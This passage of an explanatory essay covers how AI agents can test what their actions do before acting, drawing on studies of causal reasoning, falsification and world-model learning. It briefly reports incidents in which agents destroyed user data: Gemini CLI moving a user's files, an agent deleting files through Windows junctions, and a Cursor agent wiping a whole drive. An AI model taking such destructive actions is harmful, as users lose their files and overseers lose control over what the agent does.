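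If `archive` is a folder, the agent will find `probe.txt` inside it with its text intact. If the folder doesn't exist, Windows will have renamed the file, and the agent will see it listed as `archive`. The agent can then delete that file, create the folder and try again without risking a photo. Once the trial works, the agent moves one photo, checks that it opens, and moves the rest in batches. A check like this would probably have stopped Gemini CLI before it moved any of its user's files.

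The agent can learn from the trial how `move` treats a missing folder. The trial can also correct a false assumption, because it takes place in the real folders. But it shows only what happens under the conditions tested. If `archive` already holds a photo called `beach.jpg`, moving `probe.txt` there won't show what happens when the agent moves in a second `beach.jpg`. To find that out, the agent would need to run the trial with two expendable files that share a name.

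### When the first trial is already the harm

Some actions can't be tested harmlessly on a small scale. An agent can test an email tool by writing to itself, but a robot can't find out whether a particular vase survives a fall without dropping it. Gentler trials may not help, because many objects show no damage until the force passes some threshold. A robot that pushes a vase softly twenty times without breaking it has learned little about what a hard push would do.

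Detecting effects that occur by chance takes many trials. If a robot scratches the wall in one of every five slips on average, there is a 33% chance ($0.8^5$) that five slips will leave no mark. The robot would need 14 slips for a 95% chance of at least one scratch, and by then it would probably have made two or three.

The robot can sometimes experiment on a stand-in, such as a cheap glass instead of an expensive one. The result is useful only if the two are alike in the relevant way, and the robot may not know whether they are.

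### A machine that lights up

Researchers often use the blicket task, which developmental psychologists introduced in 2000, to study how well people and AI agents experiment. A machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. The participant has to work out which objects are blickets and which rule the machine follows. Under an "any one" rule, a single blicket lights up the machine, while an "all together" rule requires every blicket to be on it.

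With four objects, there are 16 possible sets of blickets and two possible rules, so the participant starts with 32 possible explanations. Under the "any one" rule, testing each object alone identifies the blickets in four tests. If there are two blickets and the rule is "all together", all four tests fail, and a participant who expects an "any one" rule may conclude that none of the objects does anything.

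A side effect can also depend on several conditions occurring together. A robot that tries bleach and an ammonia cleaner separately learns nothing about the toxic gas they produce when mixed. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the command to undo a Git commit lost information only when a merge was in progress.

In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) had language models explore a version of this task. The models reliably found "any one" rules but struggled with "all together" rules, even when the evidence for the "all together" rules was as good or better. This bias appeared across model families, sizes and prompts. It shrank when the researchers had the model generate many possible explanations and rule out those that didn't fit.

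Adults have a similar bias, while young children seem more open-minded. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) cites an experiment in which children given enough evidence inferred both kinds of rule equally well. GX-Chen and colleagues found that the models' inferences resembled those of adults rather than children, perhaps because the models had learned adult patterns of inference from their training data.

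In most of the earlier experiments, however, adults only watched someone else's tests. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 102 adults chose their own tests on four objects, two of which were blickets. Six models did the same task. The table gives the share who identified both the rule and the blickets.

| Participant | "Any one" rule | "All together" rule |
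|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| Adults | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% |

Every model did worse on the "all together" rule, but GPT-5 did only slightly worse, and it did better than the average adult. Each model had 24 trials per rule (six arrangements, each repeated four times), so small differences mean little.

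Another 102 adults watched the tests of someone in the first group, and a further 102 proposed their own tests but saw the results of someone else's tests. Under the "all together" rule, 69% of those who ran their own tests identified the blickets, compared with 45% of the watchers and 12% of the proposers. Planning a good test was evidently not enough without seeing its result. Results that didn't match their proposals may also have confused the proposers.

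Real tools can also change their behaviour after an agent has learned it. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a machine whose rule changed partway through. Some agents worked through a fixed sequence of stages, such as testing combinations and checking a hypothesis. Others also had a monitor to detect when a rule had stopped working. The stages accounted for 94% of the gain in accuracy, while the monitor mainly kept agents from settling on the old rule. Neither helped reliably when the order of the objects mattered or the machine responded only some of the time.

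### Looking for evidence against a guess

An agent can run many tests and learn little if it expects all of them to confirm its guess. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an adaptation of a classic number game. In the original, the experimenter says that 2-4-6 fits a hidden rule, and the participant proposes other triples to find the rule. Someone who guesses "even numbers that go up by two" might try 8-10-12, then 20-22-24, and get a yes each time. Trying 1-2-3 would also get a yes and show that the guess was wrong, because the rule is any three increasing numbers.

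Models that ran more tests that should fail if their guess was right also found the rule more often. Simple prompts helped, such as telling the model to make the next triple the opposite of the last one in some respect. For the six models that reasoned step by step, two such prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. In the blicket task, the "opposite" prompt raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 57% to 86%, but QwQ-32B's only from 80% to 82%. Fine-tuning on the number game also improved results in the blicket task, but less than prompting did.

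Testing cases that fit a guess can be useful, since it can refute a guess that is broader than the true rule. Jhaveri and colleagues used mostly broad rules, which favour testing cases that don't fit the guess. Broad rules are also the main concern for side effects, because an action often affects more than the agent expects. An agent that believes a command changes only one folder will confirm that belief if it checks only that folder. It has to check where it expects no change, as the agent that deleted files through Windows junctions would have needed to.

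Newer models are much better at finding hidden rules when they know there are rules to find. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 text games with secret rules and goals. Many include a "creative mode" where the player can experiment without losing lives. Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the games and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18. When Gemini received the rules in advance, it won 69 and almost stopped using creative mode, so its main difficulty was discovering the rules, not applying them. At least one person beat each game on a first attempt. In later tests reported in *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games at its highest reasoning setting.

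### Experimenting without a prompt to look

An agent working on a task usually gets no warning that a tool or object behaves strangely, so it has to notice this itself. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put twelve models in a simulated room with balls and boxes. They altered one law of physics in 14 of the 15 scenes, for example by making heavier objects fall more slowly. The models had up to 100 turns to push, throw and hold objects and build tools. Their only instruction was to explore freely and report what they learned.

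A run counted as a discovery only if the report stated the altered law correctly and experiments supported every claim in it. GPT-6 Astra met both requirements in 16.7% of runs, and the other eleven models never did. Claude Opus 5 also identified the right law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports had experimental support for every claim. Reports with more claims had more ways to fail this second requirement. The judge was another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which may have affected the comparison. Yang and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

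One scene contained a red ball with a constant force pushing it north. Pushing or throwing any object switched the force off for ten units of time. In one run, GPT-6 Astra was holding a blue ball when the red one started to move by itself. The model postponed its planned test, measured the delay and worked out the law. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its plan.

That scene also shows that an agent can check too soon. GPT-6 Astra saw the red ball stop after a push and at first concluded that no lasting force was acting on it. An agent that tries a new cleaning fluid and inspects the varnish a minute later could make the same mistake.

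A clue about the altered law raised GPT-6 Astra's discovery rate to 28.6%, while removing its ability to build tools lowered the rate to 4.8%. Allowing 500 turns instead of 100 made no real difference, because the model usually stopped after about 40.

Even in the scene with ordinary physics, 36.1% of the models' reports claimed an altered law or gave an unsupported explanation. DeepSeek Flash, for example, concluded that a grey tile had low friction because a ball travelled further on it. But the ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference.

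Passing the test requires more knowledge than an agent needs to avoid damage. In one report, GPT-6 Astra correctly described two red balls attracting each other but didn't establish how the force depended on distance. That counted as a failure, although an agent with this partial knowledge could still keep fragile red objects apart.

### Clues that agents see and don't use

A trial is no use if the agent notices the result but ignores it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, measured how often this happens by planting a task's complete solution where the agent was likely to come across it. In the coding tasks, the solution was in a file called `solution.sh` in the working folder. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday jobs such as managing email and calendars, it was available through a command described as one that "returns the complete solution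 to this task".

They tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a fine-tuned version of Command A Reasoning, with ten attempts at each task.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the clue | Runs in which it used the clue |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | Under 7% |

GLM-4.7, which judged its own runs and those of gpt-oss-120b, found no sign that the agents suspected a trap in what they wrote after seeing the clue. Usually they didn't mention the clue at all. When Engländer and colleagues put the solution in the prompt instead, agents used it much more often, so they were able to understand it. This resembles a model failing to use knowledge from its training, except that here the information was on the screen.

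More reasoning helped gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, where it used the solution in 11% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 37% at its highest. Adding a dedicated file-editing tool made agents complete more tasks but use the clue less, perhaps because they started editing without looking around first. Training on a narrow set of tasks may also make agents use the clue less. After training on AppWorld, Command A Reasoning used the clue there in 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3% after training on more varied terminal tasks.

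These models are older than today's strongest models, which may do better. But the planted clue was unusually easy to act on, since it would have finished the agent's task. An unexpected missing file in a different folder doesn't help with the task, so agents may be even more likely to ignore it.

### Learning what an action does to different objects

An agent that notices an effect should record it so that it doesn't have to repeat the trial. *CausGround* (2026) describes a method for household tasks that builds such a record by comparing the state before and after each action, as Kovalenko and Redchych did for software tools. The method describes a scene by the attributes of each object, such as whether a fridge is open, and by relations such as "the cup is on the table".

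The method tries an action under varied conditions. It treats the conditions that distinguish successful attempts from failed ones as the action's requirements, and the changes that consistently follow successful attempts as its effects. It then compares these findings across objects. For example, opening a fridge and opening a microwave both leave a door open, so it treats an open door as a general effect of opening. It records anything that holds for only one of them as specific to that object.

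Three versions of the model Qwen3.5 planned tasks with and without these records. In VirtualHome, a simulated home, average success rose from 24.9% to 53.3%. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, it rose from 43.0% to 57.0% when the models could revise their plans. One model had kept trying to sit on a chair without first walking to it, and the record supplied the requirement that it be near the chair. On questions about videos of real interactions, average accuracy rose only from 25.8% to 31.9%.

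These tests measure task success and provide little evidence about objects absent from the trials. A real robot used the method to take bread from a microwave and put it on a plate, but that was a single demonstration with familiar kinds of objects.

The split between general and specific effects is useful, but it doesn't enable a robot that has pushed only boxes and tins to predict that a new vase might break. Breaking would be an effect specific to the vase, and the robot has no record of that effect yet.

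The rules for building the record could also discard side effects. A scratch that follows one slip in five isn't a consistent change, so the method would treat it as incidental. The method also learns effects only from successful attempts, so if a failed grasp knocked over a glass, that effect would not be added to the record. For safety, an agent should also record rare and accidental changes and how often they occur.

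### Writing a program and stopping when it is wrong

Zeng and colleagues have the agent write down what it learns as a computer program. The program is a transition model that people can read. Their system, Schema, works in a cycle:

1. The agent writes or revises the program.
2. The software replays every past action and reports any result that the program gets wrong.
3. The agent searches for a plan inside the program, without acting. The plan can aim at finishing the task or at testing something it doesn't yet understand.
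4. The software carries out the plan one action at a time and cancels the rest as soon as a prediction fails.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The score combines the number of levels completed with how few actions this took compared with first-time human players, who define 100%. Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code, its ordinary coding software. With Schema, it scored 99.2% and won all 25 public games. On the public DiG-bench games, Schema raised GPT-6 Astra's wins at its medium reasoning setting from 11 to 19 out of 21 and reduced lives lost from 96 to 34. The number of lives lost is the closest these experiments come to measuring the harm done while learning.

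Zeng and colleagues tested which parts mattered by removing them one at a time and running Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest ARC-AGI-3 games.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 72.9% |
| No replay of past actions | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stop after a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

Stopping at the first wrong prediction mattered most. In one game, the player has to refuel at stations that work only once. The agent assumed it could reuse them. Without the stop, it took 42 more actions after its first wrong prediction and ran out of energy on its way back to an empty station. Stopping would have given it a chance to correct the false assumption much earlier.

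The agent also applied what it had learned to new parts of the same world. In MazeBench, a maze of 256 rooms, GPT-6 Astra learned in one room that a player on ice keeps sliding until something stops them. About 25,000 actions later, it used that rule to plan a 38-step route through a different ice maze, and every step went as predicted.

A program whose predictions have matched all past observations can still be unsafe in a new situation. After correctly predicting the results of 1,000 pushes of wooden blocks, it may be wrong about the first push of a glass, and it will then stop only after the damage is done. It also won't stop for damage that its observations leave out, such as a dirty rug.

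### Making a trial safe

Ordering trials by reversibility is difficult because an agent that doesn't know what an action does can't be sure it can undo the action. The agent usually knows more about the value of what it is testing on, so it should test first on something nobody would miss, then on something it has backed up, and only then on the real thing.

Testing an action on something expendable doesn't limit the damage if the action also affects other things. A Cursor user reported that an agent set out to delete one temporary folder, but the deletion spread across the whole drive. Testing that command on an empty folder first could have been just as destructive. The test needs a separate safeguard, such as an account that can write only to a test folder. For a robot, the safeguard could be a cap on grip force or a tray under the object.

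The agent should also write down what it expects before the trial, including what should stay the same. Afterward, it should inspect the result directly, because a message such as "1 file moved" shows at best that the program finished as its author intended. In the photo example, the agent should check that `probe.txt` is in the new folder, that its text is intact, and that the other 500 files are still where they were. If anything differs, it should stop and find out why before repeating the action.

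To test the cleaning fluid, a robot with the owner's permission could put a drop on the underside of the table and a drop of water beside it. The robot should look at both spots after a minute and again the next day. If both drops leave marks, the cause is probably moisture rather than the fluid. If the fluid leaves no mark, the robot can clean a small area on top before doing the whole table.

An agent should run even the smallest trial only if the owner would accept its worst plausible result. A mark under a table may be fine, but a broken heirloom isn't, so if a trial could break one, the robot should leave it alone or let a person handle it. Being more willing to experiment also adds risk, because an agent that runs every unfamiliar script it finds will eventually run a harmful one. It should read each script first.
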